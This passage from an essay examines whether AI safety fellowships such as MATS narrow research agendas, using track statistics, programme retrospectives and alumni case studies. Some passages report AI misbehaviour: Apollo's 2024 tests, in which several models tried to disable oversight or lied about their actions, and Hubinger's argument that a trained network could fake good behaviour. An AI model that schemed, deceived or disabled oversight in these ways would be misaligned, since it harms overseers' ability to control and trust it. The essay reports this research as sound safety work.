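Here *p* is each track's share of the people. The effective number of tracks is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Five equal tracks have an effective number of 5. If one track has 50% of the people and four others have 12.5% each, the effective number is 3.2, meaning the cohort is about as concentrated as one with 3.2 equal tracks.

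For winter 2024–25, MATS published the number of applicants to mentor, accepted mentors and trainees in each of five tracks. The accepted mentors numbered 11 in oversight and control, 8 in evaluations, 7 in interpretability, 6 in governance and 6 in "agency", which covers theoretical work on agents and cooperation. This gives

38² / (11² + 8² + 7² + 6² + 6²) = 1,444 / 306 ≈ 4.7

The table gives the same calculation for the other groups. It shows a range for the winter 2023–24 trainees because Kidd's breakdown of that cohort adds up to only 90%. The lower figure leaves out the missing 10%, and the higher one assumes that it is made up of many tiny agendas.

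| Group | Largest track | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees, winter 2023–24 | Interpretability (44%) | 3.1–3.8 |
| Applicants to mentor, winter 2024–25 | Interpretability (28%) | 4.8 |
| Accepted mentors, winter 2024–25 | Oversight and control (29%) | 4.7 |
| Trainees, winter 2024–25 | Oversight and control (31%) | 4.4 |

The mentors MATS selected in winter 2024–25 were therefore about as varied at this level as the people who wanted to be mentors. MATS accepted a much smaller share of interpretability researchers than of people in oversight and control, but the effects of the two changes on variety nearly cancelled out.

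Trainees were split unevenly among mentors, which reduced variety slightly further. Governance had 16% of the mentors but 10% of the trainees, while interpretability had 18% of the mentors and 23% of the trainees. Trainees were also more concentrated within streams than before. The median trainee shared a mentor with two others, up from one in summer 2024.

Between the two winters, trainees became more evenly spread across tracks. Critics of homogenization would expect the opposite, but two cohorts are too few to show a trend, and the categories changed in between. The earlier breakdown listed agent foundations and formal verification separately. The later one put agent foundations in the agency track, along with research on cooperation and on how AI systems acquire values, and had no separate track for formal verification.

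Changes like these can easily outweigh real differences. If we merge interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control into a single "empirical" track, the effective number for the winter 2024–25 trainees falls from 4.4 to 1.6, even though the trainees and their projects are the same. About three quarters of applicants for summer 2026 chose a track that was actually called empirical. If each applicant counts once, the effective number for that pool can't exceed 1.8, but this doesn't show that variety has collapsed since 2024.

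Broad tracks also contain a variety of views and agendas. MATS sorted its 23 mentors into ten agendas in winter 2023–24, and two interpretability researchers can disagree on almost every important question. People in different tracks, meanwhile, may share one view of the danger from AI. A better measure would count problem framings as well as topics, perhaps using the threat models in trainees' research plans.

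### The fall in interpretability's share

In winter 2023–24, interpretability accounted for 44% of trainees' research at MATS and featured in 52% of the final presentations, with mechanistic interpretability alone in 37%. Interpretability took up the whole first day of the two-day symposium. MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was relatively over-represented, and said the next cohort would do less of it and more work on evaluations, control and scalable oversight.

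By winter 2024–25, interpretability's share of trainees had roughly halved to 23%, and the number of interpretability trainees had fallen from about 28 to 18 even though the whole cohort had grown. Interpretability was still the largest track among prospective mentors who applied, so the programme's own decisions, rather than a loss of interest among mentors, probably explain much of the fall.

This episode is evidence both for and against the critics. MATS noticed that one agenda had grown too large and corrected it within a year. But such a fast change also shows that a small staff, with help from a dozen advisors, can greatly alter what several dozen newcomers learn. If they misjudge which agendas are over-represented, they can narrow the field just as quickly.

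MATS had less control over how many governance mentors it could recruit. In summer 2023 it approached seven governance and strategy researchers, but only one was interested in mentoring. It tried again for the following winter, with little success. Before the 2024 cohorts it contacted another 25 people, and seven more researchers expressed interest. It had at least four governance mentors in summer 2024 and six the following winter. Kidd suggested that other fellowships were already using most of the available mentors, and that MATS's association with alignment and the Berkeley rationalist community might put some people off.

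A commenter who works in AI policy thought MATS should emphasize governance much more, as ERA does. This might make MATS more varied, but it could leave the field unchanged if the same mentors moved from one programme to another. A programme can also specialize without narrowing the field if others specialize in something else.

Interpretability's share is harder to track after 2024. The summer 2026 admissions data put interpretability streams in the broad empirical track. The research had also changed by then, with Nanda asking his trainees to work on practical problems with current models, some of which could also count as evaluations or oversight. The share could therefore stay stable even if the research changed a lot, or fall partly because work was relabelled.

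### What published papers show

Conference papers give a wider view than MATS's own counts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) traces the topics of AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and finds large changes:

| Topic | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% |

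The paper links these shifts to the spread of large language models. Once companies released chatbots to the public, researchers had more reason to attack them, train them to behave better and build safeguards. The paper also warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 safety papers.

Whether the field narrowed depends on how we group the topics. If we count robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling as one topic, and everything outside the table as another, the effective number of topics falls from 2.6 to 2.1. If we instead count those four separately and assume they are equal in size, it rises from 2.8 to 5.0.

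Agent foundations' share of papers falls almost to zero under both groupings, which fits Wentworth's account. However, the share could fall this far with no drop in the number of agent foundations papers if the total number of papers grew about 29-fold. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the AI safety literature, finds increasing growth in publications since 2016, though the two studies chose their papers differently. Conference papers also leave out much of the theoretical work, because many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

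Theory is much better represented at MATS than at conferences. Agent foundations had 8% of trainees in winter 2023–24, and the broader agency track had 13% the following year. These figures aren't directly comparable with the share of papers, but they suggest that MATS is not the main reason for the decline of theory at conferences and may even have slowed it. Wentworth could reply that the important figure is how many of those trainees are still working on theory three years later.

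Companies' safety research is also concentrated on a few topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares work on generative AI by companies and universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It attributes 255 papers on safety and reliability to the companies and 438 to the universities, after dividing the credit for joint work. These made up about 20% of the companies' papers and 14% of the universities'. The companies focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and did little on policy or on risks that appear after a system's release. A trainee who hopes to work for them has a reason to prefer the same topics.

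Network studies instead examine who is connected to whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It divides them into AI safety, which focuses on powerful future systems, and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias. It reports 83.1% homophily, the tendency of like to connect with like.

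If one community made up 70% of the network and the other 30%, 58% of connections formed at random would stay within one community. The 83.1% figure is higher than that, which suggests a real divide. It is evidence that safety researchers are insular, but not that their agendas are becoming alike. Two communities that ignore each other may even keep the wider field varied, though they would learn less from each other.

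Labels are a problem for all these studies because two trainees who both say they work on alignment may be doing very different research. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three conceptions of alignment and says there are others. It asks researchers to specify what they are aligning and how they would measure success, and recommends that conferences separate the subareas and choose reviewers for each.

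None of these studies identifies who took part in a fellowship, so they can't show whether the programmes caused any of the changes.

### How to separate the causes

Researchers could compare trainees' research, as well as their views, with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. They would score how closely each person's work before admission decisions, including papers, blog posts and the research tasks in the application, resembled the agenda of the mentor she applied to. Two or three years later, they would score her new work the same way, excluding anything written with the mentor.

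Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and come out as follows. The figures are invented.

| Group | Before | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Near-miss applicants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| All applicants in the track | 0.20 | Not needed |

Trainees finish 0.40 above the average applicant's starting point. Selection, including the applicants' own choice of mentor, accounts for the 0.10 that was there before admission. Another 0.15 appears among people who narrowly missed a place, so it must come from outside the programme, such as from the job market or a general change of fashion. The remaining 0.15 is the effect of getting in.

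The effect of getting into a programme could still combine socialization with employers' demand for certain agendas. Researchers could separate the two by comparing trainees whose mentors' agendas lead to many jobs with trainees whose mentors' agendas lead to few. If trainees move just as close to an agenda that hardly anyone is hiring for, demand is a poor explanation. Researchers could also check whether the resemblance lasts once a trainee has a secure post and no longer needs her mentor's approval.

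The near-miss group would be an imperfect comparison because some of its members would find similar mentors at other fellowships, which would make MATS's effect look smaller than it is. MATS's waiting list is short, so researchers would probably need to combine several cohorts. They would also have to decide how to treat people who left the field or published nothing.

The programmes could have a large effect on individual trainees without narrowing the field. To test for narrowing, researchers could sort the whole field's output into the same categories every year, then calculate the effective number of agendas with and without fellowship alumni. A higher number without alumni would mean that they make the field more concentrated. Attributing this to the programmes would also require estimating what alumni would otherwise have worked on, and the near-miss applicants would again be the best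 guide.

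## Programmes and trainees that set out on their own directions

A few programmes have tried to keep newcomers from settling into established agendas. The most direct attempt was Refine, which Adam Shimi ran in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. He wanted to produce researchers with their own "radically different agendas", and he thought the programme had completely failed at this.

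### Refine's five participants

Conceptual research tries to work out what the alignment problem is and what a solution would look like. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that no existing approach seemed likely to solve the whole problem, so the field needed people to attack it from many more angles. But newcomers mostly learned from mentors who already had an approach, and they absorbed "ontological commitments", meaning assumptions about what the problem consists of. He called MATS an accelerated PhD for this reason. Newcomers who worked alone avoided these assumptions but got hardly any feedback.

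Refine paid five people for three months, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Their mentor, Shimi, was a generalist rather than a specialist, and his job was to see the strengths and weaknesses of almost any approach. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers reason. For the next ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions and limits with Shimi. If the two saw a good way to extend it, they pursued the questions the discussion had raised. If not, the participant wrote up what they had learned and started on another idea. Five established researchers, including Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, agreed to read some of the results and say whether they found them exciting.

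Shimi reported the outcomes in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, a few weeks after the cohort finished:

- Two participants were pursuing research bets of their own, though these were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still developing a research bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building.
- One felt they needed more training before working directly on alignment.

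He scored this as 0 out of 5 but was pleased in other respects. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Several researchers told him that the participants understood the alignment problem deeply, but some had already worked in the field, so that understanding didn't come entirely from Refine.

Shimi blamed his recruitment first. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat servers, where he had little chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He had also looked for people who could tolerate the strain of independent research, generate their own ideas and change their minds, but he thought every participant needed to improve in at least one of these areas. He also blamed the discussions, which had mostly covered two of his own concepts. In hindsight, he would have started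 with a survey of existing research and spent more time looking for holes in it.

A generalist mentor evidently passes on assumptions too. Shimi's proposed correction would have exposed participants to more of the established field, because he had come to think they needed to know it well before they could usefully depart from it. This is close to MATS's advice to absorb a mentor's view without deferring to it.

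He said he was stopping because a programme that really aimed at the target would take much more effort, because MATS was expanding conceptual research and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas, and because he thought his own team's research at Conjecture was more fundamental and more neglected. He had also begun to doubt the target, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He had a plan for working on that question himself.

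Five people are too few to show that the design can't work. If each participant had a 20% chance of founding a radically new agenda, a cohort of five would produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Shimi also reached his verdict very early, and a new agenda can easily take longer than three months to appear. One of the five, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, co-wrote the 2023 post that set out developmental interpretability, an unusual agenda that studies how networks change during training. Refine may have had little to do with that post.

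### PIBBSS and the import of theories from other sciences

PIBBSS recruits from other sciences and starts from the problem Shimi identified in his own recruitment. It doesn't require participants to become alignment researchers. According to Conjecture, it assembled a more varied cohort than other programmes but still struggled to attract people from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. This may be because a sociologist first has to persuade people that her question counts as AI safety, whereas a physicist can apply familiar mathematics to a neural network within a summer.

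The clearest example of what such recruitment can produce is Simplex, a research organization that Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded to apply computational mechanics to AI. Physicists developed computational mechanics to study what an observer must remember about a process's past in order to predict its future as well as possible. Suppose a process has three hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. An observer who can't see the state can only assign a probability to each one. After seeing a symbol *x*, the observer's new probability for state *j* is

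*b′*(*j*) = Σᵢ *b*(*i*) × P(*x*, *j* | *i*) / P(*x*)

Here *b*(*i*) is the old probability of state *i*, P(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the chance that a process in state *i* produces *x* and moves to *j*, and P(*x*) is the probability the observer had assigned to seeing *x*. Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for some processes the points form a fractal. In 2024 Shai, Riechers and three colleagues, including Gietelink Oldenziel, trained a small network similar to a language model only to predict the next symbol, and found the same fractal in its internal activity. They knew from the theory what to look for before they examined the network, which is rare in interpretability.

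Shai did this work as a PIBBSS affiliate, and Riechers was a MATS trainee for part of it. Riechers's MATS alumni entry, *Paul Reichers* (MATS's spelling), lists founding Simplex as his later work but omits his mentor's name. He already knew computational mechanics from physics, so he brought an agenda into the field, while other founders had to leave a mentor's agenda to find their own.

PIBBSS does not appear to have published how many of its fellows went on to start new lines of research, which would be the natural test of its design, and one success is not enough to estimate the rate. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd called for more "agenda incubators" and gave Refine and a residency run by PIBBSS and ILIAD as examples, without mentioning that Refine had missed its own target.

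### Programmes that ask for no early output

In 2026 AFFINE held a month-long seminar for thirty people, most of them with a scientific or technical background. Its organizers believe that the field has not yet found the right way to state its central problem. They argue that in such a field, the only dependable way to produce something within a few months is to accept an existing frame too early. They also expect AI systems to improve fastest at well-specified problems with checkable answers, which would make finding the right questions the scarcest human skill. So they told participants that nobody would judge them on output.

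Mentors at the seminar gave talks and individual advice, but participants were meant to learn mostly from one another. An app let anyone offer to explain a topic, and others could then arrange a session. The organizers hoped that teaching an idea would make people rethink it, and that participants would explore more freely than they would under a single mentor.

At first the participants did not believe the organizers, and kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted so they could deliver it. The organizers eventually solved this by saying outright that they wanted ambitious theoretical work, nothing empirical, and nothing on which anyone could make much progress in a month. The retrospective's most useful finding is probably that newcomers may behave as though someone is grading them even when no employer, funder or mentor has asked for results.

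But telling people to do ambitious theory and avoid experiments also frames aligning a superintelligence as a deep philosophical problem to which most current research is irrelevant. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. A high score could mean that they thought more independently or came to agree with the organizers. The format makes trainees less dependent on one mentor, but it could still produce thirty people with the same view of the danger.

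Participants also gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar, and a month later they were still in touch with about seven people from it. The organizers warned against taking such numbers seriously and said they could not measure whether people had thought more freely. They plan to schedule less, introduce the hard problems sooner, and hold another seminar, possibly by the end of the year, as well as a longer fellowship. It is too early to expect new agendas from this first seminar.

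One MATS stream tested the same idea on a smaller scale. Its mentor, apparently Richard Ngo, tried selecting trainees who would be happy just to think. He doesn't seem to have reported what became of them. His task is harder than AFFINE's because MATS trainees must still deliver a research plan and a final presentation.

The MATS pilot of 2021–22 may have come closer. One participant, commenting on Shimi's post, remembered it as more open-ended and more focused on diversity than later rounds, and found this helpful. Hubinger was the pilot's only mentor, so a programme with one mentor isn't always narrow if the mentor lets trainees choose what to think about.

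### Four trainees of Evan Hubinger

A founder can start an organization without setting a new research direction, by hiring people to work on existing questions with existing methods. She can also develop a new method while keeping the field's existing view of the danger, but the largest departure is to frame the problem in a new way.

MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes four of Hubinger's trainees, who went in different directions. Hubinger is best known for arguing that training a system to meet one objective may produce a network that internally pursues another. As Kidd summarized the argument in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a network clever enough to realize that it is in training will give the desired answers whatever its real goal is, so good behaviour does not prove that it is safe. In winter 2022–23,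 Hubinger's MATS stream was called Deceptive AI.

Johannes Treutlein stayed closest to his mentor. In summer 2022 he worked with Hubinger, a lead author, on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a paper about how people could safely use a powerful AI system that only makes predictions. Treutlein then co-wrote a paper on how to reward honest predictions when a prediction can influence the outcome, as when a forecast of a bank run helps to cause one. After starting a PhD at Berkeley, he joined Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which Hubinger leads, in 2024. He says MATS "worked as a matchmaker" between them. MATS lists conditioning predictive models among the new research agendas its fellows have helped develop, so an agenda's presence on that list doesn't show that a trainee broke away from a mentor.

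The list also includes activation engineering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs. Nina Panickssery worked on this under Hubinger in summer 2023. Suppose a researcher wants a model to flatter people less. She takes many multiple-choice questions and gives the model two copies of each, one with a flattering answer and one without. She records the activity in one layer of the network for both copies and averages the differences:

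*v* = average of (activity with flattery − activity without flattery)

While the model is answering a new question, she adds a multiple of *v* to the activity in that layer:

new activity = old activity + α*v*

A positive α should make the model flatter more, and a negative one less. Panickssery and her colleagues tested this on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Their paper won an award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

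Panickssery's work is technically very different from Hubinger's theoretical arguments, but she did not develop it alone. Alex Turner, another MATS mentor, had already led a 2023 paper on a simpler version of the method, which calculated the vector from a single pair of prompts. Turner and Hubinger both co-authored Panickssery's paper, and she later joined Anthropic, where Hubinger works. MATS is right that its trainees helped develop activation engineering, a new method within an existing framing, but their mentors did too.

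Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research after taking part in Hubinger's stream in winter 2022–23. He had a doctorate in machine learning, and at MATS he mostly wrote about interpretability. Apollo's work on scheming is arguably closer to Hubinger's agenda than Hobbhahn's work as a trainee was. In well-known tests from 2024, Apollo told models to pursue a goal and let them discover that human oversight stood in the way. Several models tried to disable the oversight or lied about what they had done.

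Hubinger had argued that training could give a model hidden goals. In its tests, Apollo mostly gave models the goal, so the results showed that models could scheme but not that training had given them goals that led them to do so. Apollo began with a largely existing agenda and has since developed new methods for it. Its view of the danger is very close to Hubinger's.

Jesse Hoogland moved furthest from Hubinger in method, although he was in the same stream and cohort as Hobbhahn. He now runs Timaeus, which studies how abilities form inside a network during training. It relies on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed long before MATS existed. According to the theory, an idealized learner chooses between possible solutions by roughly minimizing

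*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average error on them, and *λ* measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a complexity of 5, while a more complicated one has an error of 0.09 and a complexity of 25. (These figures are invented.)

| Training examples | *F*, simple solution | *F*, complicated solution | Preferred |
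|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 263 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,288 | Complicated |

The preference switches at about 20,000 examples. A learner might suddenly change how it solves a problem, even though the data arrive steadily. Researchers at Timaeus hope to detect such changes in real networks, perhaps including the moment when something dangerous begins to form. Real networks do not learn in the idealized way the theory assumes, so it is unclear how far the analogy holds.

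Timaeus studies how training produces structure of any kind, while Hubinger asks whether it could produce a deceptive system. Their motives overlap, but Timaeus's mathematics came from outside the stream. Hoogland became interested in training during MATS, then helped organize two conferences that led to the agenda. The agenda is a new method within an existing framing, though someone who thinks a theory of learning changes what counts as progress might rate it higher.

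### Founders with other mentors

Jessica Rumbelow founded Leap Labs, which MATS calls "a spin out of MATS". As a trainee in early 2023, she and Matthew Watkins found that some odd strings of text, including a Reddit user's name, made OpenAI's models evade questions, insult people or repeat the wrong word. The strings were in the models' vocabulary but had probably almost never appeared in their training data. The study of these "glitch tokens" is also on MATS's list of agendas. Leap grew out of interpretability research and has applied it to scientific discovery. This looks like a new method within an existing framing, but MATS's public material does not appear to name Rumbelow's mentor, so it can't be used to judge how far she moved from that mentor's agenda.

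Thomas Larsen changed the kind of work he did more than any of the others. His mentors, John Wentworth in summer 2022 and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the following winter, both worked on the theory of alignment. Larsen continued his research at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and is now at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Yet he seems to have kept much of his mentors' view of the danger from AI. MIRI later moved from technical research towards public advocacy too, so Larsen may simply have made a similar change earlier.

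Two more recent cases fall within familiar agendas. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi co-founded PRISM Eval, where he built a system that automatically attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, and presented it at the 2025 Paris AI summit. He is now starting another company, WeaveMind, in the incubator Seldon Lab. Kay Kozaronek is working on AI Safety Connect, a new organization that brings diplomats together with people in AI safety at events such as India's 2026 AI summit. MATS does not name a mentor for either of them.

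| Trainee | Mentor and agenda at the time | Later work | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johannes Treutlein | Hubinger, predictive models | Same agenda, then Hubinger's team | Continuation |
| Nina Panickssery | Hubinger, deceptive AI | Activation engineering, then Anthropic | New method, existing framing |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Hubinger, deceptive AI | Apollo Research | New organization, existing agenda |
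| Jesse Hoogland | Hubinger, deceptive AI | Timaeus | New method, existing framing |
| Paul Riechers | Unknown | Simplex | New method, existing framing |
| Jessica Rumbelow | Unknown | Leap Labs | New method, existing framing |
| Thomas Larsen | Wentworth and Soares, alignment theory | Center for AI Policy | New kind of work, existing framing |
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | Unknown | PRISM Eval | New organization, existing agenda |
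| Kay Kozaronek | Unknown | AI Safety Connect | New organization, existing framing |

None of the nine clearly has a new framing, even though MATS chose to publicize them, but very few established researchers have produced one either. Timaeus and Simplex are the strongest candidates for the kind of new agenda Shimi was looking for, and both took their central theory from outside AI safety. If new agendas often start with theory from outside the field, Shimi was right to worry about where he had advertised.

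### How many alumni found organizations

The best available rate comes from MATS, which said in 2025 that 10% of alumni who graduated before that year had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active. MATS did not say how many people that was, but it reported that 446 people had taken part by the end of 2025. Subtracting the 98 trainees from summer 2025 and the 77 from the previous winter leaves about 271, which gives an estimate of 27 founders.

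Other versions of the figure use different definitions. Kidd said in a fundraising comment that 10% of the same group had founded "orgs or teams", which could include a new team inside an existing company. MATS's advertisement for summer 2026 applied the 10% figure, as an approximation, to all alumni, which would be about 45 people.

These are counts of founders, not organizations, so three alumni who start one company together count three times. MATS's two recruitment notices together name seven organizations (Apollo, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Atla, Theorem and Workshop Labs) and add "and more". A full list does not appear to be public. There are therefore at least seven organizations, and probably somewhat fewer organizations than founders, although a few people have founded more than one.

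The 10% figure counts only active start-ups, not ones that closed, so the share of people who tried to start one may be higher. It was sensible to leave out people who graduated in 2025, because recent trainees have had less time to start one. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, nine of the ten respondents from the oldest cohort analysed had received funding since the programme, compared with four of the 18 from the newest.

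The founder rate is a poor measure of independence. A trainee can start a new line of research at a university without founding anything, and many founders work on existing agendas. If a third of the 27 founders had developed a new method, for example, they would make up only about 3% of alumni. The rate may also rise without trainees becoming more independent, because MATS now says it trains "researchers and founders" and its autumn 2026 track for founders selects people who already want to start something.

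Oliver Habryka doubts that starting more organizations would be good for the field. He thinks that encouraging young people to start AI safety organizations will usually produce companies that sell vaguely safety-related training environments to the big AI labs. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote it. Habryka answered that selling these environments had only recently become very profitable, and he expected many more such start-ups. Neither counted how many of the 150 organizations had their own agenda.

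### Whether MATS made the difference

Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He argues, plausibly, that founders need to know and trust one another, and that at MATS they could watch each other work for months without committing to anything. On this account, other trainees mattered more than a mentor. Hoogland's agenda also grew partly out of meetings outside his stream. The cohort may therefore do more than the mentor to help trainees set out on their own, which would count against the idea that fellowships mainly make trainees dependent on mentors.

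Still, Hobbhahn can't know what he would have done without MATS. He already had a PhD and had done alignment research independently. He has since mentored for MATS and advised it, and its advertisements include quotes from him and Hoogland. MATS is unlikely to advertise with quotes from alumni whose companies failed or who think the programme held them back.

Kidd's account of admissions makes the programme's effect harder to identify. He told Into AI Safety that MATS picks the best people rather than those it could change most, and he also described alumni as "overdetermined" to be great researchers. If MATS selects as he intends, many of the alumni who became founders would have done well anyway. Ability could explain both their departure and their success, as it could for academic protégés who flourish after leaving their mentors' topics.

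Some trainees might have been more independent without the programme. In winter 2023–24, 24% told MATS that they might otherwise have spent the time on alignment research without a mentor. Kidd has argued that this is usually a worse option, and he thinks the realistic alternative is often to get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor takes an interest. He also reported that trainees with earlier experience in the field generally thought MATS had been either much better than their alternatives or critical for finding collaborators or co-founders. Those are self-reports too, and Kidd conceded on the podcast that it is still hard to know what would have happened otherwise.

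A founder may also need her mentor's help to leave his agenda. Kidd thinks alumni have succeeded as founders partly because leading researchers vouch for them. A large non-profit funder may then give them enough money for three to six months to show some early results. But a mentor can vouch most confidently for a project he understands and thinks is promising. The founders we know about may therefore be mostly those whose mentors approved of their new direction. Someone with a stranger idea may have failed to raise money and taken a job, so she would not be counted as a founder.

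The best-known cases are also old. At least four of the 58 trainees in the winter 2022–23 cohort (Hobbhahn, Hoogland, Rumbelow and Larsen) founded organizations. They have had more time to do so than later trainees, but the programme has also changed. One commenter on Kidd's post claims that MATS has since dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. This is probably an exaggeration, since MATS still has a theory track, but Kidd agrees that its mentors have become more empirical. If time is the main explanation, the 98 trainees of summer 2025 should have founded at least six or seven organizations by about 2029, some of them as far from their mentors' work as Timaeus was from Hubinger's.
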